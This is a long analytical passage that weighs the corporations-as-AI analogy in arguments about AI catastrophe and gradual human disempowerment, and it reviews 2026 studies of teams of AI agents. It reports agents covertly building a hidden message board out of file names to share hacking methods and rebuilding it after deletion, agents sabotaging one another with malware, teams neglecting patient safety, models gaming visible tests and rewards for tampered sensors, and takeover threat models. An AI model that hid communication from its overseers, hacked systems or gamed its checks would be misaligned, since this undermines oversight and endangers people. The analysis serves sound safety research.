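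Grace used the likeness between corporations and AI to test the argument for AI catastrophe on a case where we think we already know the answer. She did not conclude that AI is safe, which sets her apart from Ted Chiang, at least as Scott Alexander read him in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. Alexander compared Chiang's argument to saying that stars are the real fusion power plants, so nobody will ever build a fusion power plant.

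### Replies that accept the danger from organizations

Some of Grace's readers were willing to condemn corporations as well. One imagined somebody warning five hundred years ago that corporations would be misaligned with people and destroy life on Earth. The reader thought the warning had proved correct, because corporations are now building the most advanced AI. But the corporations in this story are deadly only because they build deadly AI, and whether AI is deadly was the point in dispute.

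*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, another reply, challenged Grace's choice of test case. We expect the greatest danger from the most powerful AI systems, so we should compare them with the most powerful organizations, and the American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them. They would never allow a company to have its own, so companies may owe part of their good record to governments. The reply imagined a sister Earth where nobody had ever formed a group larger than a family. If its people asked us whether larger organizations were safe, telling them only about companies would be a mistake.

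This is a good correction, and it makes the conclusion sound less absurd. But Grace's argument only requires us to reject the conclusion as stated, and few people believe that states will very likely leave the universe as good as empty. A nuclear war could also start in a different way, through fear or a false alarm, without any state having goals that required it to take over the world.

Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, repeated the demand for an explanation. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper thought it was unnecessary, arguing that very large corporations could threaten humanity if no government restrained them. One example was the gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed 3,787 people. According to the commenter, the plant's majority owner, the American company Union Carbide, paid less than a dollar for each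 person affected. Even if the commenter is right about corporations, we still need an explanation. The argument offers one, that governments restrain corporations, and we then have to ask whether anybody could restrain AI.

### People who can refuse

A company acts through people, who may refuse to pursue its goals. This mainly blocks the second premise. Whatever a company's official goal is, its directors and staff want to stay alive, so the goals it really pursues are far less bad than an empty universe. The possibility of refusal also weakens the third premise, because a company can't seize control without its people's cooperation.

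The massacre at Józefów showed how unreliable refusal is when the victims are other people. Extinction is different, because the employees and their children would die too. On Arbital, Yudkowsky wrote that he could imagine a board of directors somehow trapping itself into pressing a button that turned everyone, including the board, into paperclips. But he thought companies very rarely act against the personal interests of all their directors, employees and shareholders at once.

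An AI system with no human members lacks this protection entirely, so the difference is one of kind. (An organization that replaced its staff with AI would lose the protection too.)

The AI systems of 2026 can also refuse, because developers train them to turn down many harmful requests. But these refusals depend on the same training that might have given a system bad goals, and copies of one model are likely to refuse or comply together. Suppose a plan needs ten people, each with an independent 30% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten comply is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If the plan needs ten copies of one model, which all make the same choice, the chance is 70%. People's refusals aren't fully independent either, but people vary much more than copies do. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face despite whatever refusal training they had received.

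### Speed

Except in tasks they have automated, companies are no faster than their employees. This gives governments time to respond, which blocks only the version of the third premise in which control changes hands quickly. In Grace's other version, AI systems gather power and resources over many years. Companies have had centuries to do this, so their slowness can't be the whole reason they haven't taken over.

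Although speed is a matter of degree, a large enough difference can remove a safeguard completely. A regulator that needs a month to investigate can stop a company that needs a year to carry out its plan, but if the company needs only a day, the regulator can only deal with the damage afterward.

In 2026, AI systems do many separate tasks, such as writing text and computer code, much faster than people. They have less of an advantage on projects that depend on experiments or human approval, and people still slow down much of the work AI contributes to. Anthropic's staff, for instance, reported far larger gains in their own work than METR found in the company's overall progress.

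### Coherence

A company's departments work against each other, its managers protect their own careers, and its plans change with each new chief executive. So the first premise, that corporations are goal-directed, is false, at least if "goal-directed" means pursuing a goal so consistently that taking over the world would be a natural step. Consistency is a matter of degree, since people aren't fully consistent either.

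It isn't obvious that AI will be any more coherent. The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed a "hot mess theory of intelligence", that smarter agents tend to behave less coherently. To test it, he had volunteers list 60 entities, made up of animals, famous people, organizations and AI models. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by how well each entity's behavior fits a single fixed goal. The organizations, animals and AI models ranked as smarter were also ranked as less coherent.

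These were the opinions of eleven scientists who all knew Sohl-Dickstein. They mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the word differently. He also suggested that a clever animal might look incoherent just because we understand fewer of its reasons.

Even if the pattern is real, it isn't very reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that an agent's effective power is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share of that ability it uses coherently. Suppose a start-up has an ability of 10 and directs 90% of it toward one goal, while a large company has an ability of 1,000 and directs 20%. The start-up's effective power is 9 and the large company's is 200. One LessWrong commenter thought Google was less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, but Google is also more powerful now.

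In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured coherence instead of asking people about it. They gave AI models the same tasks repeatedly and divided the models' errors into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. They defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

For example, suppose the right answer to a question is 100. One model answers 110 four times, and another answers 90, 110, 90 and 110. Both have an average squared error of 100. The first model's error is all bias, so its incoherence is zero and it looks more like an agent with the wrong goal. The second model is right on average, so its error is all variance. Its incoherence is 100%, and it looks more like an agent with no steady goal.

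Hägele and colleagues found that variance accounted for more of the error as tasks got harder and the models reasoned for longer. This is some evidence that AI failures may resemble a company's muddle more than a paperclip maximizer's plan. But the project dates from the summer of 2025, so it didn't cover the much stronger models of late 2026. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* criticizes the measure because it counts a broken model that always gives the same answer as perfectly coherent. The critic also says the study practically assumes that models don't scheme by behaving well until they have a chance to do otherwise.

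AI might also make itself more coherent. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* argues that a system able to rewrite itself would correct its inconsistencies until it could find no more, and that it would then look consistent to us too, since it would be smarter than we are. Grace had given an example of how such corrections can fail, in which an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples. The agent at first likes oranges as much as bananas. It then decides that it has overrated oranges and moves them down to the level of pears, but its preferences still go in a circle.

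The reply's answer to this is that single steps hardly matter if the system can take a great many of them quickly. Whether AI will become coherent in this way therefore depends on how fast it can improve itself. The reply allows that if many AI systems gradually build their successors for paying customers, buyers may prefer reliable products to single-minded ones.

### Rivals of equal strength

Yudkowsky describes companies as surrounded by other companies of the same size, larger alliances, governments, a public with opinions, and trading partners they can't do without. All of these are made up of people who think as fast as the company's own people. Much of the pressure on a company also falls on its directors personally, since a chief executive can go to prison for something that made the company money.

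These rivals keep the third premise from holding, whatever the company is like inside. Even a fully coherent company with terrible goals and obedient staff would still face them.

Grace gave a reason why rivals affect behavior as well as results. Taking over the world might help her find a good romance, she wrote, but it is so expensive and difficult that the idea is laughable. The same goes for an AI system that wants to increase Amazon's market share. Suppose an agent can get 60% of what it wants by working within the law, while trying to take over would get it either everything or nothing. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60%. A company's chance is close to zero, so it lobbies and advertises. A difference of degree can therefore change behavior suddenly. An AI whose chance rose from 50% to 70% would have a reason to stop obeying the law, even though its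 goal had not changed.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, gave this kind of difference as their main answer to the parity argument. They argued that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, because each includes only a small number of people, who share only some of their values and have difficulty coordinating. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million staff, or roughly one in every 4,000 people worldwide. By contrast, they argued, people will keep building more capable AI systems, and some will eventually be able to overpower everyone.

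A reader replied that this threshold moves. Spain began its conquest of the Inca Empire in the 1530s with 168 soldiers, and far fewer modern soldiers could probably do the same. Yet no single soldier today can take over even a small city, because everyone else has better weapons too. Similarly, people may learn to control AI better as it improves, and may use some AI systems to guard against others. Erik Jenner answered that AI would probably improve much faster than people's ability to deal with it, so much depends on whether AI guards can be trusted.

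AI systems still have strong rivals in 2026, since several companies have models of similar ability and states remain far more powerful than any AI system acting alone. But rivals protect us only if they side with us. In a recorded conversation about Grace's post, one participant suggested that two AIs with different goals could settle their differences by building a third AI to pursue a weighted mixture of those goals. Companies have no equally reliable method, since a merger keeps the same people and their disagreements. The other participant doubted that it would be so easy. If AIs can make new AIs only by training them, they will have as much trouble as we do giving the new ones the right goals.

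### Copies

A company can open another branch, but it can't copy its best engineer. This limits how quickly it can grow, so the third premise doesn't hold for companies. It also bears on the first premise, because new employees bring their own aims. When it comes to adding skilled minds, companies differ from AI in kind, since nobody can copy a person at all.

Grace also argued in her post that people owe their power mainly to society and not to their own intelligence, which makes copying matter more than it first appears. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. Building the first atomic bomb took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. So we shouldn't expect one AI that is somewhat smarter than a person to do what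 a whole society can.

That is a good reason not to fear one such system, but it is much less reassuring about a hundred thousand copies. Grace recognized that the total amount of AI thinking matters. She thought a combined ability just above von Neumann's would probably be too little for a takeover, but the combined ability of a million modern civilizations would probably be enough.

This difference already exists in 2026, since AI companies constantly run many copies of their models. However, the copies run on hardware that people own and can switch off, each extra copy costs money, and coordinating them is still difficult. AISafety.info expects the greatest challenge from systems that combine large numbers with high speed and exceptional thinking, a combination no company has ever had.

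### Yudkowsky's list and the fallacies

Yudkowsky wrote his Arbital entry before Grace made her demand. In it he lists ways in which a paperclip maximizer could differ from a corporation:

- It could rewrite its own basic methods of thinking, and so gain much more from each round of improvement.
- It could think and act faster than people or companies can react.
- It could run one very large mind, and add copies of itself that cooperate perfectly.
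- It could turn a small lead into an enormous one.
- It could overcome a lack of material resources by inventing new technology or manipulating people.
- It could use strategies that no human has ever imagined.
- It would actually want to kill everyone who might oppose it and turn everything else into paperclips.

He illustrates the point about leads with the example of an AI project that is two months ahead of its nearest rival. Two months is little time for human researchers, but if the leading AI starts to think a thousand times as fast as a person, it can do about 167 years' worth of thinking before its rival catches up.

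The point about technology explains why an AI might ignore threats that work on companies. Companies cooperate partly because they will have to deal with each other again and can expect to be punished later if they cheat. Yudkowsky argues that an agent able to take its opponents apart for their atoms would not have to worry about later punishment.

He also names several fallacies, including the continuum fallacy, which he wants to avoid. It consists of dismissing a distinction because there is no sharp line between the two sides. Corporations are superhuman at some tasks, but they can still differ in an important way from a machine that is superhuman at nearly all tasks.

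He thinks that saying "corporations are superintelligences!" commits the noncentral fallacy if the differences on his list matter to the question. The fallacy is to put something in a category it barely fits, then treat it as a typical member. For example, dentists hurt people for money, but it would be silly to judge them as if they were hired thugs. The alternative charge is reference class tennis, in which each side keeps proposing whichever set of past cases favors its conclusion.

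He next criticizes the two conclusions people draw from the comparison. The first, that AI is no more dangerous than corporations, is a version of what he calls the harmless supernova fallacy. People have long lived with bonfires, but that doesn't mean we could live with an exploding star. The second is that corporations are the real danger. He says this derails the discussion unless the person making the claim has first argued that superintelligence is harmless or sufficiently improbable.

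The supernova charge is fair if the only argument is that we have seen something similar before. It doesn't apply to Hanson, who also gives reasons to expect the usual restraints to keep working. The charge of derailing is fair against somebody who interrupts a discussion of AI, but a person can also warn about corporations as a problem in themselves. Several of Alexander's readers defended Chiang by saying that his essay was about capitalism and wasn't meant to show that AI is safe.

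Neither charge applies to Grace, because she drew neither conclusion. Yudkowsky's list partly meets her demand, since most of it explains why the third premise could be true of AI but false of corporations. But a paperclip maximizer wants to turn everything into paperclips by definition, so the last item assumes the first two premises instead of defending them. The whole list also describes an imaginary machine, and several items are only about what it could do. So Yudkowsky has shown that the good record of corporations wouldn't make that machine safe, but not that the AI we build will resemble it.

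### The amended argument

Here is the argument with the differences written into it. The additions are in italics.

1. People will build superhuman AI systems that pursue goals, *consistently enough to seek control when it would help, and with copies that work together.*
2. Those goals will probably be disastrous for humans if the systems pursue them fully, *and nobody inside the systems will reliably refuse to carry them out.*
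3. *The systems will think fast enough, and run in large enough numbers, to overcome the people and organizations that resist them.*
4. *No rival will be both strong enough to stop them and willing to do it for our sake.*
5. So the future will very likely be bad.

This version of the argument no longer condemns corporations, because they don't satisfy the second, third or fourth premise, and usually don't satisfy the first. But corporations are subject to all these restraints at once, so we can't tell from their record which ones are essential. An AI system subject to only some of them may or may not be as safe as a company.

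The evidence on the first premise is mixed. The measurements by Hägele's team count against it, although they come from older models. The break-in at Hugging Face supports the part about working together, but not the part about seeking control. How far ahead an AI plans also matters. Grace pointed out that somebody who cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend the time gathering resources. Jenner and Treutlein thought goals reaching a few years ahead would be dangerous enough if a takeover needed less than a year.

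On the second premise, Grace noted that image generators had learned what human faces look like, and almost never left out a nose. She suggested that AI might learn human values about as well. Jenner and Treutlein replied that the faces show only that AI can imitate examples, and nobody has examples of superhuman performance for it to imitate. They worried that training would reward outcomes that merely look good to people. For example, people may reward an AI for false readings from sensors it has tampered with, when those sensors were meant to detect problems. Experiments in which models pass the visible tests without doing the real task support this worry, but they don't show that the resulting goals would lead to a future as bad as an empty universe. Developers can train a model to refuse requests, but nobody has shown that this training would hold in a system with bad goals.

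Part of the third premise has the best support, because AI systems already run quickly and in large numbers. Whether they could overcome determined resistance is much less certain, since states control the armies, and companies own the computers. The fourth premise is false today. In the list for AI Impacts, Grace and Young suggest that people could keep it false by tracking which AI systems are trustworthy and making AI systems compete for users, as companies do. This works better against systems that misbehave early than against ones that wait to misbehave.

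Calling catastrophe "very likely" is hard to justify when the argument has four uncertain premises. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. But they probably aren't independent. An AI that could improve itself rapidly might become more coherent, faster and stronger than its rivals all at once, which is why *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* treats the intelligence explosion as the main point of disagreement. Grace concluded that a catastrophe from AI is a reasonable concern, but she couldn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

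## What changes when organizations need fewer people

Organizations need people to do their work, fight their wars, pay their taxes and put up with their decisions. People who are needed can bargain, strike or refuse, which is one reason even harmful organizations have stayed more or less tolerable. AI could remove that need one job at a time, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

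*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this process could permanently end human control over the economy, the state and culture. According to the paper, these systems serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The paper gives at least as much weight to the systems' need for human work and thought, which forces them to keep people alive, fairly healthy and willing to cooperate. We easily overlook this dependence because every economy and state so far has had it.

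In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, firms that keep human staff will lose business to firms that don't. Wages then shrink, and firms have less reason to make what people want. People who expect this also have less reason to spend years learning a profession, which speeds up the change.

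States depend on people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Suppose a government taxes all income at 30%, and spending $10 billion a year on schools raises what workers produce by $50 billion. The schools bring in $15 billion in tax, so even a ruler who cares only about revenue will pay for them. If AI does most of the work, and the same schools raise workers' output by only $5 billion, they bring in $1.5 billion and the ruler loses $8.5 billion. Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to rentier states, whose governments get most of their money from sources such as oil and have less need to listen to their citizens.

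Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides during an uprising, and Nicolae Ceaușescu's dictatorship collapsed. Automated surveillance and weapons could protect a government from both an uprising and defections by its own soldiers.

A similar argument applies to culture. Ideas have always needed people to survive, so a belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to die out. If AI systems can write, spread and act on ideas by themselves, a belief could be deadly to humans and still thrive.

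Using one system to correct another may only move the problem. If a government taxed the profits of AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Competition, one of the four restraints that Hanson relies on, makes the problem worse because it puts firms at a disadvantage if they keep people they no longer need.

Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, but they control a shrinking share of economic activity. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit's group considers human extinction a plausible result. All this could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its immediate user asked, whereas in Christiano's scenario some systems come to seek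 influence.

### A company with nobody inside

Scott Alexander had imagined the economic part of this years earlier in *Ascended Economy?*, a follow-up to his review of Hanson's book. Hanson's em firms still contain human minds, and Alexander considered what would happen if firms had none.

Alexander described a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers are supporting their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with a program that runs businesses better. Each change raises profits. An investment fund run by software buys the shares, and the batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials to other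 automated companies. If this happens everywhere, Alexander wrote, the economy will be "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless".

He gave a simpler example to explain how an economy could continue without human customers. One company turns steel into mining robots, and another uses mining robots to produce steel. If each accepts the other's product as payment, both could keep expanding forever even if nobody else wanted steel or robots.

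Alexander doubted that this would happen except by accident. The first companies must sell to humans, the next must sell to those companies, and so on, and nobody has a reason to pay for a closed loop. Humans would also be the "stockholders of last resort", because people should own the fund at the end of the chain, however many funds own each other. But a long chain could still distort what those people wanted. If each of a hundred companies preserves 99% of the goals passed to it, only about 37% of the original goals would remain.

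Alexander worried more about regulation. Companies already look for loopholes in the law, but an automated company would have no scruples except those somebody had programmed into it. It might also be hard to shut down. He imagined a taxi app with no office or staff that pays anyone who lends it a computer to run on.

Alexander didn't expect the future to look like this, because he thought a superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build a whole economy of such companies. One reader doubted it because billions of human consumers, some of whom would be extremely rich, can't be replaced as easily as managers. The thought experiment is most useful for showing that a series of sensible business decisions can remove every human purpose from a company, though whether they also remove human control depends on the owners.

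### Owners, voters and rulers

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on LessWrong, is the most detailed criticism of Kulveit's argument. It accepts that people would stop earning wages, but points out that some would still own the companies, land and computers. If AI systems can't own property, all income goes to humans. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from new copies may push them down to the cost of the hardware, as Hanson expects for ems. Governments could tax anything left over.

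The critic makes a similar point about culture and the state. AI may produce most films and news, but people with money will decide which succeed. Presidents and the heads of AI companies will keep their formal powers, and there are few enough of them to negotiate with each other. If their AI systems are honest, those systems will warn them before they lose control. The critic therefore expects a small group of people to end up with far too much power, and thinks this is about ten times more likely than everyone losing power while AI does what its users intend.

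This is a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose control, but it should not reassure most of them much, because the poorer half of the world's people own only about 2% of its wealth. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* ("AGI" is AI that can do practically any mental work a person can) argues that AI able to replace workers would weaken society's incentive to care about people and make those who already hold power more secure.

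People can also own something without controlling it, as shareholders often find with their managers. In a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's authors admitted having very little idea what the companies they owned shares in were doing. A reader answered that companies still mostly work for their shareholders, who keep buying shares because it pays. That is true today, when courts enforce shareholders' rights and managers go to prison for stealing. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) accepts that humans might live comfortably as owners of an AI economy, but doubts that competition would leave them in charge by default.

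Another reader in the discussion thought that the problem would disappear if developers could cheaply make each AI do what its user intended. People would ask their AI what was going to happen, hear that it was bad, and ask how to prevent it. Someone else replied that AI can't supply wisdom its users don't want. A person may want both a good future and the highest profit this year, and may prefer not to hear how the two conflict. An AI that respects those wishes is still doing what its user intended, even if the user ends up badly off.

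The critical notes also try to construct the best case for gradual disempowerment, which their author found more convincing than expected. In this version, about twenty companies lead in AI, and their systems don't seek power but do waste some resources on aims of their own. People who tolerate the waste get ahead of those who don't. They come to believe that the AI's projects have value, and they choose AI advisers who don't contradict them. Humanity's share of the world's resources shrinks even though individuals keep gaining on their rivals.

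Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that stories like this leave out politics. They include feedback that makes things worse but none that corrects them, so in them society slides toward catastrophe with little resistance. Jedlička expects people to organize against AI, and thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI arrives.

Workers and voters have often changed how societies use technology, which supports his view. But much of their power came from being needed. A strike by dockworkers stops a port only if machines can't unload the ships. If Kulveit and his co-authors are right, resistance will be most effective early, when the harm is still small and fewer people see a reason to resist.

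### Teams of AI agents

Researchers have begun to test what happens inside organizations made up of AI agents. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. In ten of the tasks, the AI acted as a consulting firm and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law.

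The teams' work was better for business but less ethical than the single agents' work. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of this gap came from single agents that refused the job, and leaving out all refusals reduced it to 2.27 points. When an agent in a team refused, its colleagues stopped emailing it and carried on, much as Major Trapp's battalion did without the men who stepped aside. An AI model did most of the grading, but people who rated 74 of the proposals also found a gap.

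Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one experiment, they asked for a program that would decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. This was impossible, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a perfect program that treated 27 of them and nobody else would cost

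(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

So the AI had to choose between lives and money. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, usually running each arrangement about thirty times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models they tested, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but 1 and 5 points for the remaining two.

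The gap between teams and single agents was not always larger for more capable models. In a second experiment, the AI had to recommend news articles that would attract readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview's teams scored 3 points lower on safety than its single agents, while the other models' teams scored 12 to 17 points lower.

Srinivasan's team blamed much of the sepsis gap on **diffusion of responsibility**, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it missed patients, or to try to fix it when they noticed. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but much less of the gap in the news experiment.

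Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for safety, with permission to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent. Human organizations do much the same when they appoint a safety officer. The evidence comes only from Claude models, and the two programming tasks forced a choice between safety and business goals, so we can't use it to estimate how often teams behave worse in ordinary work.

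Agents also have trouble when they work for different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one agent serving a whole group with a team in which each person had their own agent, using 77 scenarios in four settings. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for separate agents that could message each other and 7% for separate agents that could not.

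Most agents in larger teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four did something, compared with only 10% in teams of sixteen. In another setting, agents acting as personal assistants arranged group meals and trips where one person had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but often ordered before reading it.

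Paliskara's team also found remedies, though each worked only in some settings. In 70.5% of cases at a simulated clinic, separate agents for each patient both gave urgent patients an appointment in time and rebooked the people they displaced. Clearer booking instructions for every agent raised this to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. A real clinic would need weeks of training to change its staff's habits that much, if it could at all.

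Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents shared a computer system that could handle a limited number of jobs. They all tried to force their own jobs through, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports the opposite problem, in which groups of nine agents left capacity unused after all had seen the same evidence that more was available. Giving the agents different information reduced the loss. This fits the Condorcet jury theorem, in which adding voters helps little if they all make the same errors.

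Some of these problems may shrink as models improve. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, giving each agent only some of the facts, so that the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running on Mythos 5, the strongest model tested, chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. In another test, three agents had orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and didn't know their orders conflicted. They sabotaged each other with malicious software and locked each other out. Mythos 5's agents agreed to a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never ended.

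Cooperation can also be dangerous. OpenAI's agents cooperated well when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Anderson (2026) reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that they used file names to build a hidden message board, where they shared methods of attack. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were continuing. OpenAI deleted the board without realizing what it was, and the agents rebuilt it. The company had turned off its monitoring for these tests and was using models that refused fewer hacking requests, so the case is weak evidence of how agents behave under normal supervision. But it shows that a group of agents can encourage its members to misbehave, as well as let them neglect a problem.

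### Ten thousand agents and one equation

In September 2026, a team of AI agents solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about ninety years nobody knew whether they allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, running at once on an unreleased model, proved that this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They finished 88 hours after the first agents started.

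The project was free of several limits on human teams. No university could recruit 10,000 able mathematicians in a week or have them work day and night. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (pieces of text usually a little shorter than a word), or around 10 million words per agent. A person talking nonstop for 88 hours would say about 800,000.

OpenAI could also change what its workers knew and how well they thought. A group of nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem, about fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then took agents off other famous problems and gave them that solution as a starting point for Navier–Stokes. A human expert on prime numbers would need years to make the same switch. When a better-trained version of the model became available partway through the project, OpenAI moved the agents to it, which is a bigger change than an em firm could make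 by replacing tired workers with rested copies.

Coordination was still a limit. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, and they sent only 2.7 million messages, so most pairs cannot have exchanged any. OpenAI organized the agents much as a large company would organize its staff. It divided them into groups, had different groups try different approaches, and used another AI tool to collect the best ideas and pass them on.

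It isn't clear how much the size of the team mattered. OpenAI didn't say how far a hundred agents would have got with the same computing power. When Anthropic had 45 agents cooperate to find security flaws in software, they found 266, while agents working independently found 21. But the cooperating agents used about four times as much computation and searched more of the code. Within the same parts of the code, both methods found about the same number of flaws per unit of computation.

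Mathematics also suits such teams because a computer can check the result. After the agents found the proof, another model took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Teams do much worse when the answer is harder to check. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours, and the games were barely playable whether or not the agents had a chief executive.

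People still ran the Navier–Stokes project. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents, chose the problem, and decided when to move agents to it. They started after hearing rumors about other researchers' progress, which led to a dispute over credit. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the proof cost millions of dollars. So this was a human organization with an enormous artificial workforce, which its managers could have switched off at any time.

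### Whether Benthall's premises fit better

Benthall defined an organization as people together with their technology, so a company that replaces nearly all its staff with AI still counts as one as long as someone still runs it. Such a company fits some of his premises better than any organization that existed in 2012.

The biggest difference is in how organizations improve their own thinking. A human company can't upgrade the minds of its staff, but OpenAI upgraded thousands of agents within days, and Paliskara's clinic agents changed their behavior as soon as they had new instructions. In both cases people made the changes. An organization whose agents improved their own successors would satisfy this premise more fully. AI companies already use their models to speed up research, which is a step in that direction.

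AI organizations also have a better claim to be smarter than people, at least at specific tasks. A team that solves a problem that no mathematician could solve for ninety years is superhuman at that kind of mathematics. Its success is harder to attribute to one gifted employee than a company's usually is, although the model behind all the agents may deserve most of the credit. The unplayable games show that these teams are still far from outperforming people at nearly all tasks.

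It is less clear that teams of AI agents have firmer goals. AI agents don't want yachts or promotions, so they should be less distracted than human staff, but teams in the experiments ignored goals in their instructions, fought over incompatible orders or did nothing. The sepsis experiment is a new example of a group whose choices nobody could infer from its members. Unlike with Shulman's superorganisms, asking one copy would not have shown what the team would do, because a single agent chose to catch many more of the sick patients than a team of the same agents did. Dividing up the work changed the decision even though the members had the same values.

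These experiments give the least support to Benthall's suspicion that organizations might be "mean". None found a team pursuing an inhuman purpose of its own. The sepsis teams behaved like careless employees, and a safety lead with clear instructions corrected most of the problem. But a company that has replaced its staff with agents would have to rely on them to object to a harmful goal, and in Shen's experiments the other agents stopped writing to those that objected.
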